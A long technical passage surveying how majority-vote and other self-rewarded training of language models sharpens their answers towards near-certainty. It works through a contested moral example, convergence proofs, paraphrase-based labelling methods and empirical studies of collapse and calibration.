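| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99996 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The last three columns differ because the penalty uses different reference models. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, write the objective in the usual way, with the initial model as the reference throughout. The penalty then always pulls back towards 55/45, so further rounds can't take the share past the value in the third column. In the derivation by He and colleagues, the reference for each round is the model at the start of that round. Each vote then adds another $1/\beta$ to the log-odds, and nothing pulls the model back towards its initial state. Resetting the reference over $k$ rounds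 has the same effect as keeping it fixed and dividing $\beta$ by $k$, so two rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same result as one round at $\beta = 0.5$.

A fixed reference helps only if the penalty is large. To keep "report" below 60%, $\beta$ would have to be about 4.9. By default, He and colleagues train with no penalty, and when they added one with $\beta = 0.005$, it barely delayed the collapse. This is unsurprising given the formula, since at that setting a single vote multiplies the target odds by $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits. Even a fixed reference would therefore leave the minority answer with almost no probability.

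An answer can win the vote and become more likely without having a majority. Suppose the model answers "report" 40% of the time, "do not report" 35% and "talk to the friend first" 25%. With $\beta = 0.5$, one round in which "report" wins changes these to 83%, 10% and 7%. Two more rounds, with the reference reset each time, raise "report" to 97% and then 99.6%. The two losing answers keep their ratio of 7 to 5 because each round lowers both by the same factor. If the program had counted them together as "do not report yet", they would have started with 60%, and the same procedure would have driven "report" towards zero.

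A pull towards equal shares, which developers use to keep a model exploring, does not preserve the split either. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses the expected dynamics when a response's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength $c$ pulls the model towards giving every answer equally often. With three answers and $c$ below 1/3, almost every starting point leads to a state dominated by the answer that was most common at the start. At $c = 0.1$, that answer ends up with about 93%. If $c$ is above 3/8, every starting point ends at equal thirds. Between 1/3 and 3/8, the outcome depends on where the model starts. None of these settings makes 40/35/25 a stable outcome. Hwang and Hwang also conclude that raising the sampling temperature changes how fast a model collapses under such rewards, but not whether it collapses.

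### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues state the long-run result as a theorem about repeated votes, with one training step after each. It makes two assumptions:

1. The same answer wins in every round.
2. The probability of that answer strictly increases in every round.

It concludes that the probability converges to 1 and the remaining error shrinks geometrically at the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$. In the limit, the model gives only the winning answer, while the different arguments for it keep their original relative probabilities. The exam model would still write varied reasoning, but it would always end in "report".

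The second assumption is too weak for this conclusion. A probability that goes 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.725 and so on, with each gain half the last, keeps increasing but never passes 0.75. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition that every step covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance from the current probability to that round's optimum. This forces the limit to be 1, because if the probability levelled off at 0.75, the next round's optimum would still be well above that, and covering a fixed fraction of the distance would carry the model past 0.75.

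The stated rate, $e^{-1/\beta}$, needs a still stronger condition. According to the appendix, it is exact only if every step reaches the optimum. At $\beta = 0.5$, a full step eventually removes about 86% of the remaining error per round, while a step that covers a tenth of the distance removes about 9%. Even full steps start more slowly. Starting from 0.55, the error falls to 22% of its previous size in the first round, 15% in the second and 14% in the third, and the ratio approaches the theoretical 13.5%. Two inequalities in the appendix are slightly wrong because they apply this limiting rate from the first round, but the error still shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round and the limit is still 1.

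The theorem assumes that the reference resets each round. With a fixed reference at $\beta = 0.5$, the exam model would stop at 0.90, so the theorem doesn't imply that every penalised vote reward leads to certainty.

The first assumption matters more for contested questions. He and colleagues tested it by training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answer to each problem never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. On one problem it went from 6.6% to 18% by step 10, 80% by step 20 and 99% by step 50. This is good evidence that even a small plurality can take over. But using 1,024 samples removes nearly all the chance variation from a vote. If a model gave one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the less common answer would lead such a vote less than 0.1% of the time.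 He and colleagues normally use only eight samples, so chance has a much larger effect on which answer wins.

*PowerFlow* (2026) gives a second proof of convergence to the same limit, without assuming a stable winner. The proof averages the reward over all possible vote outcomes, so the initially most probable answer always has the advantage. The theorem explicitly excludes the sampled process, in which training uses one vote at a time.

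### Near a tie, chance picks the winner

The averaged and sampled processes differ most on questions like the exam question. With nine votes and a model that favours "report" 55/45, "do not report" wins 38% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ and full updates, as before, the reward averaged over possible outcomes is 0.62 for "report" and 0.38 for "do not report", so one update would move the model to about 67% "report". A real run uses a single majority result, which moves the model to 90% "report" if that side wins and to 86% "do not report" if the other side wins.

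After that, the outcome is nearly settled. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time loses a nine-sample vote less than once in a thousand times, and one it gives 86% of the time loses about four times in a thousand. If the reference resets each round, the model would therefore become nearly certain of the answer it originally gave less often in about 38% of such runs. A fixed reference limits how far the model can move in either direction, but the direction still depends largely on the luck of the first vote.

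Training in smaller steps gives the lead more time to show itself, because many votes contribute before the model commits. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out how much this helps. When two answers are close, the lead tends to widen, since the leader wins more votes, while the randomness of each vote adds noise. They show that for small steps the runner-up overtakes and wins with probability

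$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap in log-odds, $\eta$ is the effective step size and $\bar\sigma$ is a constant that collects the noise from the votes. In their illustration, with ten options and two close leaders, the runner-up wins 30% of simulated runs.

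For the exam question, $\zeta_0$ is 0.20, and with nine votes per step the paper's definitions give a $\bar\sigma$ of about 0.46. At an effective step of 0.1, the median in the main experiments, one vote can move the log-odds by up to about 0.05, a quarter of the initial lead. The formula then gives "do not report" about an 8% chance of winning. That chance rises to about 21% at a step of 0.3 and is negligible at 0.01. The 38% figure applies when a single vote decides everything. A careful training run with smaller steps would follow the model's initial lean much more reliably, but the other answer would still disappear.

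Hwang and colleagues used three language models and ten-option multiple-choice questions to test the underlying model of training. Before training, they forecast the winning answer to each question from the starting probabilities and from how strongly a change to one answer affects the others. These forecasts were more accurate than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. In the sets where training continued after one answer had reached 95% probability, that answer stayed ahead on all 1,792 questions. The answers were single letters and the objective had no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the precise probabilities may not carry over to a model that reasons at length.

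The experiments also showed that luck can affect the outcome through more than the votes on the question itself. All answers share the same network, so training that makes a third answer less likely can also make whichever leading answer the network represents more similarly to it less likely. This can shift the outcome towards the runner-up even if the votes between the two leaders are fair. It can happen in the three-answer version of the exam question, but not in the two-answer version.

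Other questions trained at the same time interfere in a similar way. When Hwang and colleagues trained on sets of 64 questions at once, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with a predicted 83% if each question had been trained alone. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies this coupling in simulations that start from exactly balanced preferences, where only sampling noise can start a collapse. A run counts as collapsed when most problems end up with the same answer. Contested moral questions trained in one batch might therefore move together, with a chance shift on one affecting several others.

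*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed to avoid a wrong winner scales with one over the square of the gap between the top two answers. The gap is 10 points for a 55/45 split and 5 points for 40/35/25, so the three-way question needs about four times as many samples. By the paper's formula, about 2,400 samples are enough to identify the leader of the three-way split with 95% confidence. Few developers would draw that many for a single question, and doing so would only make the vote more reliable at choosing the 40% answer and discarding the other 60% of responses.

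### Learners that sample and learners that choose

Cognitive scientists met a similar problem when they studied how languages change from one generation to the next. In their model, called iterated learning, each learner hears some examples from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about the language, and produces examples for the next. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) summarises the main result, by Griffiths and Kalish. Suppose all learners start with the same prior (their beliefs before hearing anything), update it by Bayes' rule, and pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to their updated beliefs. After enough generations, the proportion of learners who hold each hypothesis matches the prior, so a 55/45 prior produces a 55/45 split.

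Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths showed that the result changes if learners pick the most probable hypothesis instead. Suppose, for example, that there are two possible languages with prior probabilities of 55% and 45%, and each learner hears two words, each of which fits the speaker's language with probability 0.8 and the other language otherwise. If both words fit the same language, the learner adopts it. If they conflict, the learner adopts the first language because its prior is higher. A learner who hears a speaker of the first language therefore adopts the second only if both words are misleading, which happens 4% of the time. A learner who hears a speaker of the second language adopts the first if either word is misleading, which happens 36% of the time. In the long run, 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 90% of learners have the first language.

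A prior of 51/49 would also lead to a 90/10 split in this example, because the prior matters only for breaking ties. But choosing the most probable hypothesis doesn't always exaggerate the prior's lead. If each learner heard just one word, there would be no ties, learners would always choose the hypothesis that word favored, and the long-run split would be 50/50.

The sampling learners resemble neutral self-training, and the choosing learners resemble the majority vote. But each new learner starts from the original prior, which keeps pulling the chain back. In ordinary self-training, each round starts from the model the last round produced, so an accidental shift becomes the new starting point. Neutral self-training can therefore drift permanently to one side, while a chain of sampling learners keeps returning to 55/45. A fixed reference model provides some of the same pull as a shared prior,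 but resetting the reference to the latest model removes it.

Sampling learners don't necessarily stay where they began, either. Zhu and Griffiths ran the procedure on GPT-4 without training it, by feeding its answers back as the data for the next prompt. In one task, GPT-4 used the results of ten coin flips to estimate how often the coin would land heads, and that estimate determined the next ten flips. Runs that started at 30%, 50% and 70% heads drifted towards 0% or 100% within 12 rounds. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as reflecting GPT-4's prior about such proportions, which resembles the prior people show in similar experiments. So unselected sampling preserves a 50/50 starting point only if the learner's prior supports it.

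### Sharpening as a formal goal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, treat near-certainty as the aim of training, whereas the analyses so far treat it as something that happens along the way. They suppose that a model contains useful knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out, because it is easier to recognise a likely response than to produce one. Training should then shift the model towards the responses it rates most highly, and in their main analysis the rating is the log-probability of the whole response under the original model. They call a model $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it gives at least $1-\delta$ of its probability to the original model's most probable response or responses.

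This definition doesn't depend on correctness. If we treat each answer to the exam question as a single response, a model that moves from 55/45 to 99/1 is sharpened on that prompt with $\delta = 0.01$. Whether this is an improvement depends on a separate hypothesis, that the most probable responses are also the best ones. Huang, Block and colleagues find support for this hypothesis on reasoning tasks, where they can check the answers.

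Using a whole response as the unit also matters. The model could reach one answer by many different arguments, giving that answer the largest vote share, while its single most probable response ends in the other answer. Sharpening towards that response would then favour the answer that loses the vote.

The difficulty of sharpening provably depends on coverage, which is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the original model gives to its most probable response. If p is one in a million, a method that relies on sampling may need an enormous number of draws to find that response. In the simplified exam question, p is 55%, so one or two draws are usually enough. Contested questions with a few short answers are therefore among the easiest to sharpen.

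The two training methods treat a near-tie very differently. The first draws $N$ responses, keeps the one with the highest probability and fine-tunes on it. Because it compares probabilities instead of counting votes, it picks "report" whenever "report" appears at least once. With nine draws this happens 99.9% of the time, compared with 62% for a nine-sample vote. Even a 50.1/49.9 split would give 99.8%, so a tiny lead almost always decides the target.

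The second method uses the log-probability as a reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for diverging from the original model. The optimum is the original distribution raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescaled to sum to 1. At $\beta = 1$ this squares the odds, which moves 55/45 only to 60/40, whereas a vote reward with the same penalty moves it to 77/23. At $\beta = 0.1$ the leading answer reaches 90%, compared with 99.996% under the vote reward. Two answers with similar probabilities earn similar rewards, so favoring one over the other gains little reward. Huang, Block and colleagues regard this as an obstacle, and their guarantee for the method requires the best response to be more probable than any other by some minimum ratio. For a contested question the same property is a partial safeguard, because the reward favors the leading answer less when its lead is smaller. An exact tie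 would remain at any $\beta$, while a vote reward would break it.

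## Voting within one prompt and voting across contexts

So far, the 55/45 split has come from asking a model the same question in the same words many times. Users vary the wording, the order of the options and the details they mention, and all of these can shift the answers. One model might answer "report" 55% of the time on every version of the exam question. Another might do so 80% of the time on half the versions and 30% on the rest, which also averages 55%. For the second model, the effect of majority-vote self-training depends on whether the program counts the votes for each version separately or pools them.

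### Separating the two sources of uncertainty

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed an early way to tell the two sources apart. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, where one action is clearly better (such as slowing down for a pedestrian), and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, where neither is (such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die when she asks). They gave it to 28 language models, presenting each scenario in six forms that combined three question templates with two option orders. For the high-ambiguity scenarios, they drew ten answers per form at temperature 1.

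If $p_i$ is the answer distribution under form $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $n$ forms, the total entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_i \,\|\, \bar p\right]$$

The first part is the average uncertainty when the form stays fixed, and the second measures how much the forms differ from one another.

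A model can look undecided because it is uncertain within one form of a question or because its answer changes between forms. Several of the smallest models were unsure of the obvious answer in low-ambiguity scenarios. Small OpenAI models such as text-ada-001 gave confident answers that changed with the template or the order of the options. Small models from Google and BigScience were more consistent across forms but uncertain within each one.

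Most of the 28 models were highly uncertain in the high-ambiguity scenarios. A few of the larger ones, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leaned clearly to one side, with splits of about 80/20 on average. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced these leanings.

Newer models are more decisive. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios, again using six forms and collecting ten answers per form. For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing to break the moral rule at stake was below one half, and it tended to be below a quarter for newer releases from most developers.

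### How large each source is

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 nearly always repeat their moral verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models assign fault by choosing one of five verdicts. For 200 of the posts, they drew 15 verdicts per model at temperature 0.4 and computed the normalised entropy, which is the entropy divided by its maximum for five verdicts. It averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A 55/45 split between two verdicts would score 0.43, so GPT-4.1 can have split that evenly on at most a tenth of the posts, and DeepSeek V3 on at most just over a third.

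They also changed the posts or the instructions and counted how often the verdict flipped.

| What changed | Share of verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| A small edit, such as a different trivial detail | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as the narrator's self-doubt or friends' support | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions | 22.5% |
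| Explanation requested before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts, only the story | 55.0% |

The last figure is partly a result of models giving advice without assigning fault, which they did in 21% of those responses.

Three runs of an unchanged post disagreed in 8.3% of cases, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of small edits as largely chance. This comparison makes the edits look more harmless than they probably are. The 8.3% figure includes any disagreement among three runs, whereas a flip is a difference between one new run and the most common verdict of three. If there are only two possible verdicts, a single rerun of the unchanged post would differ from the most common verdict between a third and two thirds as often, or about 3% to 6% of the time. Small edits therefore probably have some effect of their own, though much less than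 changing the point of view does.

Posts that drew more varied verdicts when the same prompt was repeated were also more likely to flip when the text changed. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the paper's results section, although its abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. The fitted chance of a flip was 15–25% at a normalised entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4, which is close to the value for a 55/45 split.

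Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found a similar pattern in ten frontier models. Huang asked them about 20 moral dilemmas in many forms, including pairs such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" A model's answers to the two questions were consistent when it clearly favoured one course of action, but often conflicted when it was near a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was strongly biased towards answering "no", whichever course that endorsed, and more weakly biased towards the option printed last.

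The models also rated each dilemma on numerical scales, which let Huang compare the effects of repetition and question form. In the median configuration, repetition accounted for 9.8% of the variance between forms and the form for 90.2%. These figures come from graded ratings with four or five repeats per form, so repetition probably accounts for a larger share with single yes-or-no verdicts.

Studies of other models and questions also find that context changes answers in ways that resampling does not. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options changed 14.3% of a model's verdicts on high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios before self-rewarded training on moral arguments, and 6.6% afterwards. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which covers 500 political opinion questions, six models usually gave the same answer in all four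 repeats, but cues about the asker's politics shifted all six models' answers in the same direction. For questions with known answers, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that rewording changed whether an answer was correct more often than resampling did in 11 of 12 settings. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for rewording and 6.6% for resampling.

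All these changes leave the underlying problem mostly unchanged. Sauter and Schirmer instead changed details that moral psychologists consider relevant. They spelled out the harm that breaking a rule would prevent, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Most average shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, the same changes shifted human answers by 8.3, 10.5 and 12.2 points respectively.

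### The same average, two different losses

Suppose the exam question comes in two equally common versions, and the model answers "report" 80% of the time to version A and 30% of the time to version B. If "report" counts as 1 and "do not report" as 0, the variance of the answers is $p(1-p)$, which splits in the same way as entropy:

$$\underbrace{0.55 \times 0.45}_{\text{total: } 0.2475} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.7\right)}_{\text{within versions: } 0.185} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.25^2 + 0.25^2\right)}_{\text{between versions: } 0.0625}$$

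About three quarters of the variance remains when the version is fixed, and the other quarter comes from the difference between versions. The 50-point gap is deliberately large. With a 10-point gap, typical of the average shifts that Sauter and Schirmer found, the variance between versions would be only 0.0025, or 1% of the total. But individual questions can shift much more than the average.

The table shows how voting affects the two versions. The one-round rows use the odds update from the previous section with $\beta = 0.5$, which multiplies the winner's odds by 7.39. The limits assume that the reference resets each round and the same answer keeps winning.

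| | "Report" in A | "Report" in B | Average | Variance within | Variance between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% | 55% | 0.185 | 0.0625 |
| Separate votes, one round | 97% | 5% | 51% | 0.042 | 0.208 |
| Separate votes, limit | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pooled vote, one round | 97% | 76% | 86% | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| Pooled vote, limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With separate votes, "report" wins in A and "do not report" wins in B. The model becomes certain in each version, so its answer depends entirely on which version a user writes. A developer who tested the trained model on a mixture of both versions would see a 50/50 split overall, with slightly more variance than before, and might wrongly conclude that the model was still uncertain.

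With a pooled vote, "report" wins, and training pushes both versions towards it. The odds of "report" remain 9.3 times as high in A as in B, because the vote multiplies both odds by the same factor. But once both probabilities are close to 100%, that difference no longer shows up in the answers.

Chance also matters less when the votes are separate. With 32 samples per version, the less common answer almost never wins in A and wins about 0.5% of the time in B. If the program pools the same 64 samples, the combined split is close, so "do not report" wins about 14% of the time.

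The result of a pooled vote also depends on how many samples come from each version. "Report" leads only if version A supplies more than 40% of the samples. If A supplies a third, "report" gets 47% of the pooled vote and loses, even though the model's behaviour in each version hasn't changed. Scherrer and colleagues faced the same choice when measuring a model's overall answer. They note that nobody knows how often users ask a question in each form, so the analyst has to choose the weights, and different weights can lead to different conclusions.

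Methods such as TTRL vote on each prompt separately. If the training set has only one version of each question, the vote doesn't show how the model answers other versions. The table also leaves out any effect that training on one version has on the answers to the other.

### Requiring agreement across paraphrases

Some methods try to improve their labels by asking the same question in more than one way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, do this by exchanging labels between an original question and a paraphrase. One variant works as follows:

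1. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question while keeping its meaning.
2. The model in training answers the original eight times and the paraphrase eight times.
3. A program finds the most frequent answer to each version.
4. Responses to the original earn a reward for matching the paraphrase's most frequent answer, and responses to the paraphrase earn one for matching the original's.

The exchange makes it harder for a model to earn rewards by settling on an arbitrary answer to one wording. (Another variant takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model and doesn't need paraphrases.)

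If A and B are paraphrases in the exam example, the exchange at first pushes each version towards the other's answer. Version A starts with an 80% probability of "report" and receives the label "do not report", while B starts at 30% and receives "report". If training moves the log-odds of both versions in small, equal steps, B reaches 50% when A is still at about 63%. After that, "report" leads in both versions, so both receive it as their label and both probabilities climb towards 100%. Large steps can instead make the versions swap majority answers. A full update at $\beta = 0.5$ would take A to 35% and B to 76%, and the next update, with the reference reset, would reverse the change.

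Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, use one shared label for both versions. The model writes its own paraphrase and answers both the original and the paraphrase, usually 16 times each. If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are the vote shares of answer $a$ in the two versions, the label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so an answer needs support in both versions. Suppose one wording of the exam question gives 60% "report", 35% "talk to the friend first" and 5% "do not report", and another gives 15%, 35% and 50%. "Report" has the most pooled votes, with an average share of 37.5%. But its harmonic mean is 24%, while "talk to the friend first" has a harmonic mean of 35% and becomes the label.

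When there are only two possible answers, the harmonic mean always picks the winner of the pooled vote. In the 80/30 example, "report" scores 0.44 and "do not report" scores 0.31. The paper's theorem in favour of the harmonic mean assumes that each answer's two shares sum to less than 1. With two answers, the four shares sum to 2, so the answers cannot both meet that condition. For the binary exam question, Self-Harmony therefore chooses the same label as pooling and pushes both versions towards "report".

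The case for both methods is that a correct answer depends on what a question means, while many mistakes depend on how it is worded. Changing the names and setting of an arithmetic problem shouldn't change the answer, but it may keep a model from using the same faulty shortcut. Wang and colleagues formally assume that, across equivalent questions, the probability of the correct answer stays about the same while the probabilities of wrong answers vary. To support this, they show that models repeat correct answers across paraphrases considerably more often than wrong ones. Self-Harmony came first in 28 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

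But a mistake that doesn't depend on wording will recur with every paraphrase. Some paraphrases also change the meaning. When GPT-4o solved 200 problems in both original and paraphrased form, its two answers matched only 89% of the time.

The method of combining labels made little difference to accuracy. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 79.8% with the harmonic mean, 79.0% with separate votes and 78.4% with exchanged labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested a Qwen3-8B model on MATH500 and found that exchanged labels did slightly better than separate votes, 81.2% to 80.2%. On the exam question, this choice determines whether the model ends up with one fixed answer or two opposite ones. Developers who look only at mathematics benchmarks therefore have little reason to care about a setting that could matter a great deal for value questions.

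### When context is noise and when it is a reason

Suppose versions A and B differ only in which option comes first. The order of the options shouldn't affect whether to report a friend, so the 50-point gap is a defect. A pooled vote would remove the gap, while separate votes would widen it by training the model to always choose the answer it already gives most often for each order.

Now suppose that in version A the exam licenses people to treat patients, and in version B it earns them a certificate that nobody relies on. The gap may then reflect a good reason, since unqualified medical staff can hurt people. Separate votes would preserve the distinction but make it absolute, while a pooled vote would train the model to report the friend in both versions.

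The vote counts are 80/30 in both examples, so they can't show whether the difference between the prompts is morally relevant. Someone has to decide beforehand which prompts count as the same question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats a pair of options as the same question in either order, and presents both orders to reduce the effect of position. The decision can be harder for wording. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if people could reasonably read the paraphrases differently.

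One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts is a borderline case. The narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question, three of the four switched to blaming the narrator. The narrator's conduct was the same in both versions, which suggests a framing effect. But the new sentence might be evidence that the narrator hadn't taken the girlfriend's complaint seriously. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such cues mix new moral evidence with the way it is presented.

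Whether a detail is relevant is sometimes a contested value question. Sauter and Schirmer's survey respondents were more willing to break a rule for family than for strangers. Some people think family ties justify this difference, while others consider it a bias. Pooling votes across the family and stranger versions of a scenario would train the model as if the difference were a bias. We can't settle the question by checking whether people's judgments change with a detail, because their moral judgments also change with the order of scenarios and the wording of questions, which hardly anyone would defend as reasons.

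This decision can go unnoticed when paraphrasing is automatic. Self-Harmony's prompt lets the model rewrite a problem by changing the point of view, adding distracting information or turning an abstract idea into a story. These are reasonable ways to disguise an arithmetic problem, but they could change the facts that bear on the answer to a moral question. Even faithful changes in point of view were among those that flipped the most verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments.

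Even when a difference between versions is clearly noise, training can remove it without removing the model's uncertainty. If a model answers "report" 80% of the time with the options in one order and 30% in the other, only because of the order, it could instead answer "report" 55% of the time in both. The variance between versions would then be zero, and the variance within each would be 0.2475. A pooled vote also removes the effect of order, but it trains the model to give the same answer every time.

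## What has been measured on questions with known answers

The calculations so far describe idealised training. Experiments on mathematics, science and trivia show how much sharpening happens in practice. Some of their measurements, such as how often a model gives each answer and how many different answers it still produces, would work just as well on the exam question, but measures of accuracy and calibration would not. The studies also measure different kinds of confidence, and only some measure vote share.

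### Sharpening without a vote

Sumit and colleagues measured what happens when a model trains on its own answers without any selection among them. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions once each with its reasoning mode off. They then trained it on those answers in two passes, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. They tested each version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

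They measured the probability of the chosen option on the test and the entropy of each token in the trivia answers. Neither is vote share, although very low token entropy means that repeated samples will mostly agree when answers are short and given without reasoning.

The model became more certain over four rounds, with token entropy falling 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117. Accuracy barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. The chance that the model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one went from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise.

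The original model's average confidence was already 96%, far above its accuracy, so it had little room to become more overconfident. To measure the effect on calibration, Sumit and colleagues therefore chose a temperature at which the original model's confidence matched its accuracy, then applied the same temperature to the final model. At that temperature, the final model's average confidence was 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy.

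Accuracy also fell among the fifth of answers the model was most confident in, from 86.7% to 80.0%. This is a difference of only eight questions out of 120, but a broader measure that gives extra weight to confident answers also fell in all three training runs, each time by more than chance would explain.

To find the cause of the entropy loss, the researchers varied how often the model trained on each answer and whether top-p sampling cut off unlikely tokens. The table shows the share of entropy left after four rounds, calculated here from their average loss per round.

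| Training on the model's own answers | Entropy left after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 (the standard setup) | 40% |
| Two passes, no cut-off | 54% |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers, top-p 0.95 | 60% |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 79% |
| One pass, no cut-off | 101% |

Two passes over half the answers removed about twice as much entropy as one pass over all of them, with the same number of training steps. Repetition therefore has an effect beyond the amount of training. The cut-off explains most of the rest. Sumit and colleagues ran each of the two setups without a cut-off only once, so those figures are less certain.

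Confidence on the multiple-choice test changed even in the last setup, where entropy stayed flat, and ended 7.3 points below accuracy on the corrected scale. Two measures can move separately even when both are based on token probability, so one staying stable doesn't show that the model's uncertainty is intact.

Training on answers the model already favours seems to speed up the loss of entropy. In a single run, 47% of the entropy remained after training on the more confident half of the answers, compared with 60% after training on a random half. Majority voting also selects answers the model favours, and several studies have directly measured its effect on vote share.

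### How far votes concentrate

Prasad and colleagues found that the most frequent answer's vote share rose after every round of ScPO, on both sets of mathematics problems and on a set of logic puzzles. They suggest three causes: the model becomes more accurate, preference training reduces the variety of its responses, and the model learns to give in a single response the answer that a vote would have selected.

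The accuracy figures fit the last of these causes, an increase in the model's accuracy. On GSM8K, a vote over eight samples beat a single greedy response by 10.5 points after one round of training and by 7.2 points after two. The model can't become more accurate on the exam question, but the other two causes don't depend on a right answer and could still operate there.

Gkountouras and colleagues found that the average vote share of the most frequent answer on 83 AMC problems rose from 0.68 to 0.81 after only about a dozen updates of CANON training. Because CANON learns from a teacher and not directly from the vote, we can't infer from this result what training on a plain vote would do. When Gkountouras and colleagues let the teacher change along with the model, instead of keeping it frozen, the entropy of the model's output fell to zero within a handful of steps.

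*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest results for plain majority voting. The study used TTRL-style training on benchmark problems, with eight samples per question. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was right in 6.9% of its attempts at the 30 AIME 2024 problems and solved seven of them at least once in 16 attempts. After training, it solved two of the problems on every attempt and never solved the other 28, so its accuracy was 6.67%.

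Average accuracy hardly changed, even though the model had lost nearly all the correct answers it used to give only some of the time. Majority voting would treat the answer "do not report" the same way, because the reward depends only on how often an answer appears.

### Whether the first preference survives

To test whether training changes a model's preferences or only strengthens them, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 epochs. They used an entropy reward with no majority vote. A response earned more if the model had given its tokens a higher average log-probability.

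On 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the model's greedy answer was right, but the model became more confident. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually right while the greedy answer was still wrong, so the reward reinforced a correct answer the model could already produce.

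The experiment tracked only whether the greedy answer was right, so He and colleagues would have counted a switch from one wrong answer to another among the 22. This makes the result slightly weaker evidence that preferences persist than the figure suggests. Their four-problem vote test, in which the winner never changed, is closer to the exam question, although its votes were unusually large.

### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

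In longer runs on many problems, training on votes first helps and then does harm. He et al. trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems with a majority-vote reward, and another with the correct answers. At first the vote-trained copy matched or beat the other on three benchmarks. Then its accuracy fell, even though its vote reward kept rising. Its entropy also fell faster than the other copy's.

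Nearly every tested setting of the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples eventually led to a decline, and the choice of setting mostly affected when it began. With the most stable combination found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

Ye and colleagues measured the variety of answers during a collapse like this. They trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and counted the different final answers in each batch. The count dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer to whole batches of unrelated problems.

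The reward makes this outcome stable. If a model writes "0" in the answer box for every problem, its samples always agree and every response earns the full reward. GRPO updates a model using differences in reward within each group, and here there are none, so the model stays as it is.

Ye and colleagues explain that one answer can spread from question to question because a model uses many of the same parameters whenever it writes that answer. If an answer happens to win several votes in a batch, training makes it more likely on other questions too, where it then wins more votes.

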